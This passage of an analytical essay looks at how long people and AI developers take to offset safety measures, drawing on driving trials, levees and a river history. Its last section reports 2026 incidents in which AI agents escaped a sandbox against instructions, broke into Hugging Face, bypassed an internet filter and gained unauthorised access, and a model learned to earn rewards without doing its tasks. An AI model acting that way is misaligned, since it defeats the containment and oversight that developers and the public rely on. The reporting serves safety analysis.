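With r = 0.6, the case with a ceiling of 11.5, the measure helps at every moment. The index drops from 0.5 to 0.4, then drifts back up to 0.46. The short-run effect is therefore −0.10 and the long-run effect is −0.04, so mistaking the short-run effect for the long-run one would overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.5. In general this factor is 1/(1 − r), which is 10 at r = 0.9. Since compensation is probably partial in most fields, this error in size may be more common than an error in sign.

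H changes when the crossovers happen but not the index's final value. If the lab took six years instead of three to make half its response, both crossovers would come twice as late and the credit from the safer years would be twice as large. Trammell therefore advises people who want to reduce risk to prefer, other things being equal, fields where it would be a long time before anyone could compensate for a safety measure. That seems right for any fixed period, but a longer delay doesn't reduce the risk after the response is complete.

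The idea that short-run gains turn into long-run losses is much older than the debate about AI. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, claimed that a policy that improves things in the short run usually makes them worse in the long run. He had built computer models of companies, cities and finally the whole world. In one run of his world model, technology halves the pollution that industry produces. This delays the pollution crisis by 20 years, but the population has grown 25% by then, so more people suffer from the collapse.

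Forrester's "usually" is hard to defend as a general rule. In his world model, growth continues until some pressure stops it, so if one pressure eases, growth is almost bound to use up the relief. This resembles Trammell's lab without a ceiling, and the adjustment equation gives the same result only when r is above 1. Sterman's list of policies undermined by people's reactions includes a case closer to ordinary risk compensation. Once antiretroviral drugs had sharply reduced deaths from HIV, the virus seemed less frightening, and in some communities people took more risks and new infections began to rise after years of decline. Sterman doesn't estimate how much of the rise the drugs caused, so we can't tell whether r was 0.1 or 2.

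### A response that comes in jumps

A smooth curve poorly describes a developer that changes its system only when it releases a new version. Suppose the lab releases a version every three years, and each release moves C half the remaining way towards 15. Its C equals the smooth lab's just after each release, then stays fixed until the next one while the smooth lab's C keeps moving towards 15.

The hazard index is now 0.4 until year 3, 0.5 until year 6, 0.55 until year 9 and 0.575 until year 12. From year 3 to year 6, current risk is the same as without the measure, so it becomes higher only at year 6. Accumulated risk becomes higher at year 11 instead of year 6.9. A bolder lab might go straight to C = 15 at its first release. The index would then be 0.4 for three years and 0.6 after that, so current risk would become higher at year 3 and accumulated risk at year 6. Before that release, the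 lab's record would show no trend towards more risk.

Averaging over many developers smooths out the jumps. If each developer independently has a 21% chance per year of making its one big release, the average C across a large industry follows the original smooth curve almost exactly. The adjustment equation can therefore describe an industry reasonably well even though it describes each firm in it badly.

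Jumps also make H difficult to estimate. Caballero and Engel's *Adjustment Is Much Slower Than You Think* shows that when responses are infrequent and lumpy, the standard method of fitting a gradual adjustment makes them look much faster than they are. For the interest rate that the US central bank targets, the actual response to shocks was less than half as fast as the estimated one. If the same bias affected an estimate for a single AI developer, the developer's true half-life would be longer than estimated, and the crossover would come later than predicted.

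The jump itself may be dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint in AI development, separates the hazard of running systems at a given level of capability from the hazard of increasing capability quickly. The hazard index in the worked example includes only the first. If the second is large, responding in jumps causes a spike in risk at every release, and the current risk could briefly exceed the no-measure level well before the dates above.

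### When the harm comes first

So far, the safeguard has taken effect immediately and the lab has responded later. If the lab responds before the safeguard takes effect, the harm can come first.

Treatments that are worse at first and better later are familiar in medicine. *Life expectancy difference and life expectancy ratio* reanalyses a trial of the drug ADI-PEG20 in 68 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The survival curves crossed at about 10 months. Life expectancy was half a month lower with the drug than without it before the crossing, and 3.8 months higher afterwards. The later gain wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few patients. A single average over the whole trial suggested a benefit throughout.

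*A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* includes a simulated treatment with the same gap between the two crossover dates. The treatment triples the risk of death for two months and then cuts it to 43% of the risk in the control group. Current risk crosses over at month 2, but by simple arithmetic, survival does not cross over until about month 9. Until then, a smaller share of treated patients than of control patients has survived, even though the treatment eventually saves lives.

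#### Anticipation

Suppose the lab learns two years in advance that the safeguard is coming and starts moving towards C = 15 straight away. S is still 20, so the hazard index climbs from 0.5 to 0.59 before the safeguard exists. When the safeguard arrives, the index drops to 0.47. One year later it is back at 0.5 and still rising towards 0.6. The protective period has shrunk from three years to one, and it offsets only about an eighth of the extra risk the lab took while waiting.

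With the ceiling of 11.5, anticipation reverses the order, making the measure harmful at first and permanently protective afterwards. The index rises to 0.53 in the two years before the safeguard arrives, falls to 0.42 when it does, and settles at 0.46.

A lab that followed Trammell's formula strictly wouldn't raise C early, because C = 10 is its best choice while S is 20. It might prepare the larger system in advance and switch it on when the safeguard is ready, which would take the index directly from 0.5 to 0.6. But real developers make commitments that are hard to postpone, such as customer contracts and announced release dates. If the lab has already reached C = 15 and the safeguard is late, the index is 15/20 = 0.75, which is worse than any value in the original example.

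Anticipation can also make a lab hold back, as in some of the race models. If the lab cut C from 10 to 8 until the safeguard arrived, the index would be 0.4 during the wait, and the benefit would begin before the safeguard was in place. Whether the lab holds back presumably depends on whether it expects to lose its position in the race by waiting.

#### Safety measures that take years to work

People may also respond to the promise of a measure before it has had much effect. Sterman describes a 1988 study of how long firms took to halve the defects generated by a process. This took as little as a few months for simple processes, such as reducing operators' errors in a workshop, and several years or more for complex ones, such as product development.

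Safety research often builds up in a similar way. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, each month of research at the labs' normal effort adds a little safety knowledge, which lowers all later hazard. The first month cuts the hazard by about 8%. It falls by half after about eight months, and to 36% of what it would otherwise have been after a year. These rates are assumptions of the model, but a gradual decline seems plausible for research whose results build on one another.

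In the worked example, suppose S approaches 25 gradually, with half the improvement arriving in G years, while the lab moves towards the C that suits the finished safeguard. If G is three years, the same as H, the protective period disappears. The index rises from 0.5 on the first day to 0.56 at year 3 and ends at 0.6. The safeguard ends up as good as in the original example and the lab responds no faster, but the measure never looks protective.

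Harm comes first whenever G, the improvement half-life, is longer than H/r. For the lab with r = 2, that limit is a year and a half. A lab that compensates less has a higher limit, but even partial compensation can put the harm first if the safeguard is slow. With the ceiling of 11.5, r is 0.6 and the limit is five years. If G is nine years, the index rises to about 0.51 and stays above 0.5 for roughly a decade before falling towards 0.46. Accumulated risk remains higher than without the measure until about year 18. An observer who watched this measure for ten years could correctly find that it had raised the risk of an accident, even though it lowers the risk in the long run.

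All this assumes that the lab responds to promised safety. If it responds only to safety already achieved, its target for C rises no faster than S, and its actual C lags behind that target. The hazard index then falls first, as in the original example, however slow the safeguard is. The order of benefit and harm therefore depends partly on what people believe about an unfinished measure. A developer that waits for test results before expanding will again have a protective period first.

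## How long did people take to respond to safer cars and flood defences?

The worked example's figure of three years for the lab to make half its response was only an illustration. People have taken anywhere from a few hours of driving to several decades to respond to real safety measures. Much of the difference comes from what they had to do first. A driver with a new system only has to learn what it can handle. A country's drivers have to lose old habits and buy newer cars, and a town behind a new levee has to find land, money and builders.

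Researchers have usually measured either behaviour or accidents, and few set out to measure a lag. If a driver looks at her phone more often, her behaviour has changed, but nobody can calculate a compensation ratio without knowing how many crashes the extra glances cause. A disappointing crash count, meanwhile, could mean that drivers became careless or that the device never worked very well.

### Weeks: partial driving automation

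Volvo's Pilot Assist holds a car at a set speed, keeps its distance from the car in front and steers it along its lane. The driver still has to watch the road and hold the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers around Boston a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks and filmed them driving.

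In the first results, which covered ten drivers, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues found that the longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021). The researchers had to recode all the Volvo footage after finding errors. The corrected figures, now in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), show that signs of disengagement were over three times as likely after a month, and hands-free driving was 17 times as likely.

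IIHS describes both figures as changes since the start of the study, but the 17 seems to be a comparison with manual driving. In a later analysis of the same group, the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17.4 times the odds in manual driving and about 9.6 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Despite these large ratios, the drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2% later.

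The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covers 29 drivers, with the original ten as group A. The table shows the share of highway driving time drivers spent on distractions that needed their hands and eyes, such as phones, dashboard controls, food and grooming. The last column shows each group's average hours of Pilot Assist per driver.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist use per driver, weeks 1–2 |
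|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 10 minutes |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 14 minutes |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 2 hours |

At the start of the month, groups A and B were distracted about half as often with Pilot Assist as without it, but by the end they were distracted more often with it. Researchers running a two-week trial might have concluded that Pilot Assist makes people more attentive, although most of the early differences weren't statistically significant.

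Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their Pilot Assist time throughout, with no significant increase. Familiarity may have had no effect on them, or they may have finished learning within the first two weeks, when they used Pilot Assist about twelve times as much per person as group A did. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that a lot of driving on roads where the system works well may bring the distraction on sooner.

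If so, this lag is better measured in hours of use than in weeks. The trial can't establish this, because group C also differed in other ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove long distances on highways, and had stressed the system's benefits when training them. Volvo had also updated the software, so that the steering stayed on through more stretches of road and the warnings became more insistent.

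The evidence for the increase in groups A and B is weak. The analysed footage of Pilot Assist in the last two weeks came to about an hour for group A and 36 minutes for group B, so one or two people could have produced much of the change. For group A, the 95% confidence interval for the change in overall distraction ran from a 4% fall to an elevenfold increase. Drivers in groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, without Pilot Assist. They may simply have relaxed in a borrowed car fitted with cameras.

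#### Learning to satisfy the safeguard

Drivers can also learn how a safeguard detects carelessness. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a trial in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a while, it issued a reminder, then louder alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

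Over some 12,000 miles the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per mile rose by 26% and escalated alarms fell by 64%. The alarms fell because the drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. In the seconds around each alert, they spent more time than before looking away from the road or driving with both hands off the wheel. Counting only the escalated alarms would therefore have made the drivers seem to have become more careful.

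Some of the numbers depend heavily on individual drivers. One driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. The Tesla trial also did not measure how the extra inattention affected safety, and IIHS says this is hard to judge because each alert became shorter while the lapses became more frequent.

#### A longer trial that found little extra distraction

The results of a similar trial in Utah were much less worrying. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed 30 commuters for six to eight weeks in five models of car. The drivers texted and made calls about as much with automation as without it, and the only distraction that increased was listening to the radio. They didn't use the automation more often as the weeks passed, and they used it less when traffic or weather made driving difficult. But the system's warnings became more frequent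 over time, which suggests that the drivers were supervising it less closely.

Unlike the Boston trials, this trial had control days. On one random day each week, the researchers told people not to use the automation. Drivers showed more fatigue and fidgeting with automation than when they chose to drive manually, but no more than on the control days. They had been turning the system on during easy, boring stretches of road, where they would have been tired and fidgety anyway. The same choice could explain part of the gap between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the Volvo trial, but it could explain the increase over time only if drivers had also changed where they used the system.

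None of these trials measured crashes, so none of them gives a compensation ratio. It is also unclear whether partial automation directly improves safety. A 2020 IIHS review found that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a safety benefit from adding lane-centring to cruise control, so there may be no benefit for riskier driving to offset. By contrast, Reagan and colleagues note that cars with systems that warn of a crash or brake to avoid one have repeatedly been found to crash less than cars without them, so any added carelessness among their drivers hasn't cancelled the whole benefit.

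### Years: habits, brakes and new cars

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, on 3 September 1967, offers unusual evidence of how long caution lasts. The switch must have looked dangerous to drivers, and accidents fell sharply. According to the figures usually quoted, motor insurance claims fell by about 40% but returned to normal about six weeks later, and accident rates were back to their old level by 1969.

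This is the second half of the process on its own, in which people who have been careful find that nothing bad happens and go back to their old habits. It isn't risk compensation in the usual sense, because nobody had made the roads safer. The two recovery times differ by a factor of more than ten. Insurance claims mostly reflect minor collisions, which may have returned to their usual level faster than serious accidents did. Sweden had also lowered its speed limits for the switch and run a huge publicity campaign, so the drivers' own caution accounts for only part of the fall.

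#### Racing drivers

Trammell considered the evidence for compensation especially strong in NASCAR. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as stock cars became safer, but not by enough to cancel the whole benefit. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied the head and neck restraint that NASCAR made compulsory in October 2001, after several drivers had died. Accidents then became more frequent.

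A race produces an exact record of who crashed and when, so the accident counts are unusually good. But a crash in NASCAR often does little harm, and a driver who accepts more crashes for a better chance of winning may be no more likely to die. We can't learn much about the lag from either study, because both compare seasons or races with different equipment instead of following drivers from the day a device arrived. Because ordinary motorists gain nothing by arriving first, they probably respond less than racing drivers.

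#### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer. They worked very well on test tracks. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, describe a trial that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. It tested risk homeostasis, the theory that drivers aim for a level of risk they find acceptable. ABS doesn't change that level, so under this theory it should have no lasting effect on accidents.

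The results fit the theory fairly well. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of taxis had the same overall crash rate, whereas an analysis of earlier German crashes had predicted that ABS on every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe ones. But the groups had different kinds of crashes, and those that ABS seemed to cause were less serious than those it prevented, so total harm probably fell. Compensation was therefore roughly full when measured by the number of crashes but only partial when measured by harm.

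Random assignment makes this evidence stronger than most, because careful drivers couldn't choose the better brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl also identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. But they collected the accident data in 1981–83 and the behaviour data in 1985–86, so the trial shows that drivers responded within the first three years but not when they began to. Taxi drivers brake so often that they could have learned what ABS does within a few shifts.

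American data on ordinary motorists are harder to interpret. Evans compared seven General Motors models that had no ABS in 1991 and had it as standard in 1992. He used police records of crashes in five states during 1992 and 1993, so the cars were about two years old at most. The ranges are one standard error.

| Type of crash | Change with ABS |
|---|---|
| On wet roads, compared with dry roads | 10% lower (± 3) |
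| Hitting a pedestrian, compared with other crashes | 22% lower (± 11) |
| Rolling over, compared with other crashes | 39% higher (± 16) |
| Running into the car in front, wet roads | 32% lower (± 8) |
| Being hit from behind, wet roads | 30% higher (± 14) |

At least one of the increases has a simpler explanation than compensation. A car that stops sooner on a wet road gives the driver behind less time to react, however careful its own driver is. The rollovers could come from faster driving, or from drivers who could now keep steering in an emergency and swerved off the road.

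The wet-road figure is also only a comparison with dry roads, so it would look the same if ABS had no effect in the wet but led people to drive worse in the dry. Other studies Evans lists have conflicting results. In Canadian insurance data, ABS was associated with 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost was almost unchanged.

#### Safety rules for a whole country

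Peltzman's 1975 study examined the safety equipment that American regulators required in new cars from the second half of the 1960s. He estimated how road deaths before the rules had depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, and projected those relationships forward to 1972. Actual deaths were about as high as projected. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents. He concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit.

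Later economists used much the same data and got different answers. Graham and Garber (1984) showed that the result depended on how Peltzman had set up his equations. Crandall and Graham (1984) found that offsetting behaviour cancelled only part of the direct benefit to the people inside the cars. Peltzman had deduced a change in behaviour from a gap between expected and actual deaths, without observing anyone driving, so any error in the expected number would look like a change in behaviour.

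Because people replace their cars gradually, a lag in drivers' responses is hard to find in national data. The rules applied only to new cars, and in 1972 many Americans were still driving older ones. Each buyer might have adapted to a safer car within a month, but the national response would have spread over a decade or more as people traded in their old cars. The direct effect would have spread over the same years. Researchers therefore can't use total deaths to distinguish a quick response by each buyer from a slow response among all drivers.

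Seat-belt and helmet laws change behaviour in existing cars and on existing motorcycles, so they avoid the wait for new vehicles. Evans's estimate that drivers offset at most a tenth of the benefit of seat-belt laws is one of the clearest findings of little compensation. But Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), reviewing earlier work in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, cite one study in which belt laws were followed by more deaths both inside and outside cars. They also cite a 29 to 33% fall in deaths for American motorcycle helmet laws, and a meta-analysis that found clear benefits from bicycle helmets and limited evidence of any harm.

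Vertlib and colleagues studied every speeding ticket that the Israeli police issued in 2018, matched to 2.6 million cars. Models with systems that warn drivers about lane changes, the car ahead or pedestrians had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets. When the researchers used parking tickets to account for how readily drivers break rules, the link remained only for models whose drivers were prone to violations.

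A single year of tickets can't show whether people sped up after they got the system or whether fast drivers bought better-equipped cars. Researchers disagreed about the same question for airbags. One study found that drivers with airbags were more aggressive and endangered others, and another attributed this to the kind of people who chose to buy airbags.

### Decades: building behind levees

A levee can lead people to build on land they would otherwise have avoided. The geographer Gilbert White described this in 1945, and researchers now call it the levee effect. The flood risk to an individual house may fall as soon as engineers finish the levee, but every new house adds to what a flood could destroy. Building spreads plot by plot over many years, because someone has to buy the land, get permission to build and find buyers.

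Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house-building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect weakened over time but was still present decades later. They conclude that extra building may partially offset the benefit of further investment in levees.

They measured houses, and estimating flood damage from that requires more information. An invented example shows roughly how much such a growth rate could offset a levee's benefit. Suppose a levee halves each house's yearly flood losses, and the number of houses grows by 3% a year instead of 2%. After ten years there are 10% more houses than there would have been without the levee, and the compensation ratio r is 0.1. After 30 years there are 34% more, and r is 0.34. Compensation is full after 71 years, when there are twice as many houses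 as there would have been without the levee.

An evaluation after ten years would therefore find almost no compensation, and that finding would be accurate for that period. Since the real effect fades, r would rise more slowly than in the example and might never reach 1. A levee that cuts losses by more than half is also harder to offset. But the example assumes that the levee protects every house equally well forever, and levees sometimes fail.

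#### Higher risk behind the levee without extra building

UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a study of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi. The researchers modelled floods of four sizes with and without the levees, and accounted for the chance that a levee breaks. For up to a third of the homes behind the levees, and 22% of the commercial buildings, the risk of flood damage was higher with the levees than without them. Yet the levees prevented about $51 million of damage a year in total, mostly to farming.

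This result came from the catastrophic damage when a levee gives way, so it isn't evidence of a delayed response, although it often comes up alongside the levee effect. A home can be worse off on the day the levee is finished, even if nobody ever builds another house. Nicholas Pinter, who led the study, gives Natomas, near Sacramento, as an example of building that did follow protection. A levee was built there around a largely empty floodplain, and billions of dollars of new construction came after it. UC Davis gives no estimate of how much that construction offset the benefit of the levee.

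#### The Shinano River

The most detailed history comes from Japan's longest river, the Shinano, which reaches the sea at the city of Niigata. Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026), in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*, used government records to reconstruct a century of building along it. In 1924 engineers completed the Okozu channel, which diverts floodwater to the sea from a point 60 km upstream of the city. The river through Niigata then seemed larger than necessary, and between 1933 and 1942 the prefecture filled in about 190 hectares of it and put schools, hospitals, offices and homes on the new land.

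The work narrowed the river from 800 metres to 273 and cut its capacity from about 4,500 cubic metres a second to 1,530. Engineers had chosen the lower capacity to match a flood in 1925, as was normal at the time. To make up for the lost capacity, the national government built a second channel, the Sekiya, completed in 1972. Floods in 1978, 2004 and 2011 exceeded what the narrowed river could have carried alone. The original river could have carried all three with some improvements to its banks.

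The response began nine years after the Okozu channel opened and was over within 18. The 48 years between the two channels, which Ishiwatari and colleagues stress, is how long it took to repair the damage to the river's capacity. The first flood to exceed the reduced capacity came after 54 years. Anyone who measured the lag by waiting for such a flood would have overestimated it several times over.

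The response came so quickly once it started partly because filling in land was profitable. The first 63 hectares cost 3.3 million yen to fill in and were worth about 50 million. Even the second channel, the Sekiya, began as part of a plan for more building. In 1963, nine years before the Sekiya could carry the floodwater, the prefecture was already planning to use up the new protection by filling in another 109 hectares once it was in place. The prefecture dropped the plan after an earthquake in 1964 wrecked the market for riverside land.

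The size of the offset is less clear than the dates. At 2015 prices, the new land was worth 290 billion yen, while filling in the river and building the Sekiya channel cost 588 billion, a net loss of 298 billion. Ishiwatari and colleagues also give a worst case of almost 12 trillion yen, but most of that is flood damage that the Sekiya channel prevented.

Neither sum includes the benefit of the Okozu channel, which is the direct effect needed to calculate any compensation ratio. An older estimate they quote put that benefit at 4.5 trillion yen in 1986. The price years don't match, but the Sekiya channel cost only 365 billion yen, so compensation looks partial once the repair is counted. Nobody has worked out whether the city was more or less likely to flood during the 30 years in between than before 1924.

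This is also one city, and the role of people's sense of safety is assumed. Ishiwatari and colleagues write that the first channel lowered the perceived risk of flooding, but they have no surveys from the 1930s to show it. A growing port might have filled in its river anyway. Protection hasn't always made people feel safe elsewhere. Starominski-Uehara (2021) found that residents below a dam in Brisbane still took precautions because they remembered earlier floods. Drivers get feedback every time they brake, but people on a floodplain may go a generation without any, so the time since the last disaster may matter as much as the age of the levee.

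### Lags and compensation compared

The lag in this table is the time from the safety measure to people's response, not to the first accident caused by that response. "Unknown" means that the study measured behaviour but not the harm it caused. No case here clearly shows compensation outweighing the measure's safety benefit.

| Case | Type of response | Measured | Lag | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
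| Volvo trial, groups A and B | More distraction | Behaviour | 2 to 4 weeks | Unknown |
| Volvo trial, group C | High distraction, no rise over time | Behaviour | Under 2 weeks, if there was a lag | Unknown |
| Tesla trial | Stopping alerts without paying more attention | Behaviour | Within 4 weeks | Unknown |
| Utah commuters | More warnings, little extra distraction | Behaviour | Within 6 to 8 weeks | Unknown, little sign of any |
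| Sweden's switch to the right | Extra caution faded | Claims and accidents | 6 weeks to 2 years | Does not apply, as the roads were no safer |
| NASCAR | More reckless racing | Accidents | Not measured | Partial |
| Munich taxis | Less careful driving | Accidents, then behaviour | Within 3 years | Full by number of crashes, partial by harm |
| US car safety rules | Riskier driving, deduced from deaths | Accidents | Within about 6 years | Full (Peltzman), partial (later critics) |
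| Seat-belt laws (Evans) | Little change | Accidents | Not measured | None, or a tenth at most |
| Warning systems in Israel | More speeding by violation-prone drivers | Behaviour | Not measured | Unknown |
| New US levees | More house-building | Building | Decades, weakening with time | Probably partial |
| Sny Island levees | None studied | Modelled flood damage | Does not apply | Does not apply |
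| Shinano River | City built on the riverbed | Building and river capacity | 9 to 18 years | Probably partial after the repair, unknown before it |

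## Do AI developers and users respond to better safeguards, and how fast?

AI developers have had only a few years to respond to better safeguards, while drivers and towns have had decades to respond to safer cars and levees. Most of the evidence on how developers respond comes from their own announcements.

### Training from human feedback

The oldest suggested example is Trammell's idea, in *Notes on risk compensation*, that training from human feedback (RLHF) made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models. If this is true, at least one lab released a model it would otherwise have held back, because RLHF had made it reliable enough. Trammell names no such lab or model.

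Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* asks whether the research sped up AI by making models more useful and profitable. He thought the effect was small. He argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue in early 2023 because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies were increasingly likely to have adopted RLHF anyway. A critic in the comments credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of investment into AI. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, which he put at 2 to 5% of total AI investment. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

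That estimate is not evidence for or against Trammell's suggestion. Extra investment could speed up AI by a few weeks even if no lab felt reassured, and a reassured lab could release a riskier model without speeding up research. The estimate also covers a whole product launch, including a free and convenient chat window.

Other remarks in the same debate come closer to Trammell's point. The critic thought that without RLHF, developers would have found it much harder to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. If so, RLHF removed a reason to hold chatbots back. But the critic also mentioned Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which another user guessed had been trained without RLHF. The critic called Sydney "economically unviable", yet if the guess was right, Microsoft was willing to release a chatbot without RLHF.

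Christiano began working on RLHF in 2017, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. If reassurance from RLHF contributed to the release, that response came about five years after the research began. Language models also became far stronger over those years, which alone may explain the release.

### Company rules that tie release to safeguards

A company that promises not to release a system until certain safeguards exist has announced its capability response in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In the first version, Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP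 v3.0*.

Under such a rule, finishing a required safeguard a month early may bring the release forward by a month, but only if the safeguard is the last thing to be ready. If the model is still in training, finishing the safeguard early doesn't change the release date.

A fixed limit on acceptable risk also resembles risk homeostasis. A company that always works right up to its limit will respond to each safety gain by adding capability until it reaches the limit again, so it fully compensates for the gain. A company has no need to do this if it stays well below the limit for other reasons, such as cost.

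Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could replace the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make their systems secure enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal them. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

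The looser rule should reduce risk compensation. If a company will go ahead whether or not the recommended safeguards exist, creating them can't cause it to go ahead. Risk compensation then offsets less of the benefit of safety work, but the risk is higher to begin with.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, ties safeguards to levels of capability. For cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework allowed OpenAI to release Astra once the company judged that the safeguards "sufficiently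 minimize the risk of severe harm".

These rules depend on the company's own view of how well its safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company's filters against help with biological weapons, introduced in May 2025, did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. In Trammell's model, a lab that overestimates its safety work in this way chooses too much capability.

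### Work that stopped and restarted in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the task's public instructions for participants, which were to post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. To do this, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

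After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

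A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems, then reviewed its research projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks.

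Meanwhile, OpenAI had found signs that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might be at the Critical level. On 7 August it announced that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It restarted its large RL run on 28 August, declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, and launched the model two days later.

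Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes several times the company stopped its own work. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks used in training, for about a month. It found problems in over 10% of the environments and fixed these before using them again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before resuming its earlier work.

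Anthropic later discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external tests, and it paused cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic started checking its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case. The pause came about three months after the first incident that justified it.

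In September another OpenAI agent got past a filter on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

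The last column gives another possible reason the work restarted or, in the final case, stopped. Most of these reasons are guesses.

| Work | Stopped | Restarted | Time stopped | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview training | February | From an earlier saved version | 3 days of training lost | Ordinary debugging |
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | April | About May | About a month | Messy code needed an overhaul anyway |
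| Anthropic: most new product features | Early April | Early summer, for most teams | 2 to 3 months | Engineers' move was temporary from the start |
| OpenAI: internal access to the long-running model | No date given | Several weeks before 20 July | Unknown | Staff wanted a useful model back |
| OpenAI: some RL training | After the July break-in | Two weeks later | 14 days | Delays to research were costly |
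| OpenAI: large RL run | After the July break-in | 28 August | About 6 weeks at most | Future versions of Astra needed it |
| OpenAI: Astra's release | 7 August | 3 September | 27 days | Commercial timing |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests | After 23 July | By 31 August | Under 6 weeks | New models needed testing |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | After 23 July | Mostly by 31 August | Several weeks | Training new models required them |
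| OpenAI: training its most capable models | Late September | No date given | Unknown | Does not apply |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | No date given | Unknown | Poor fit with other product plans |

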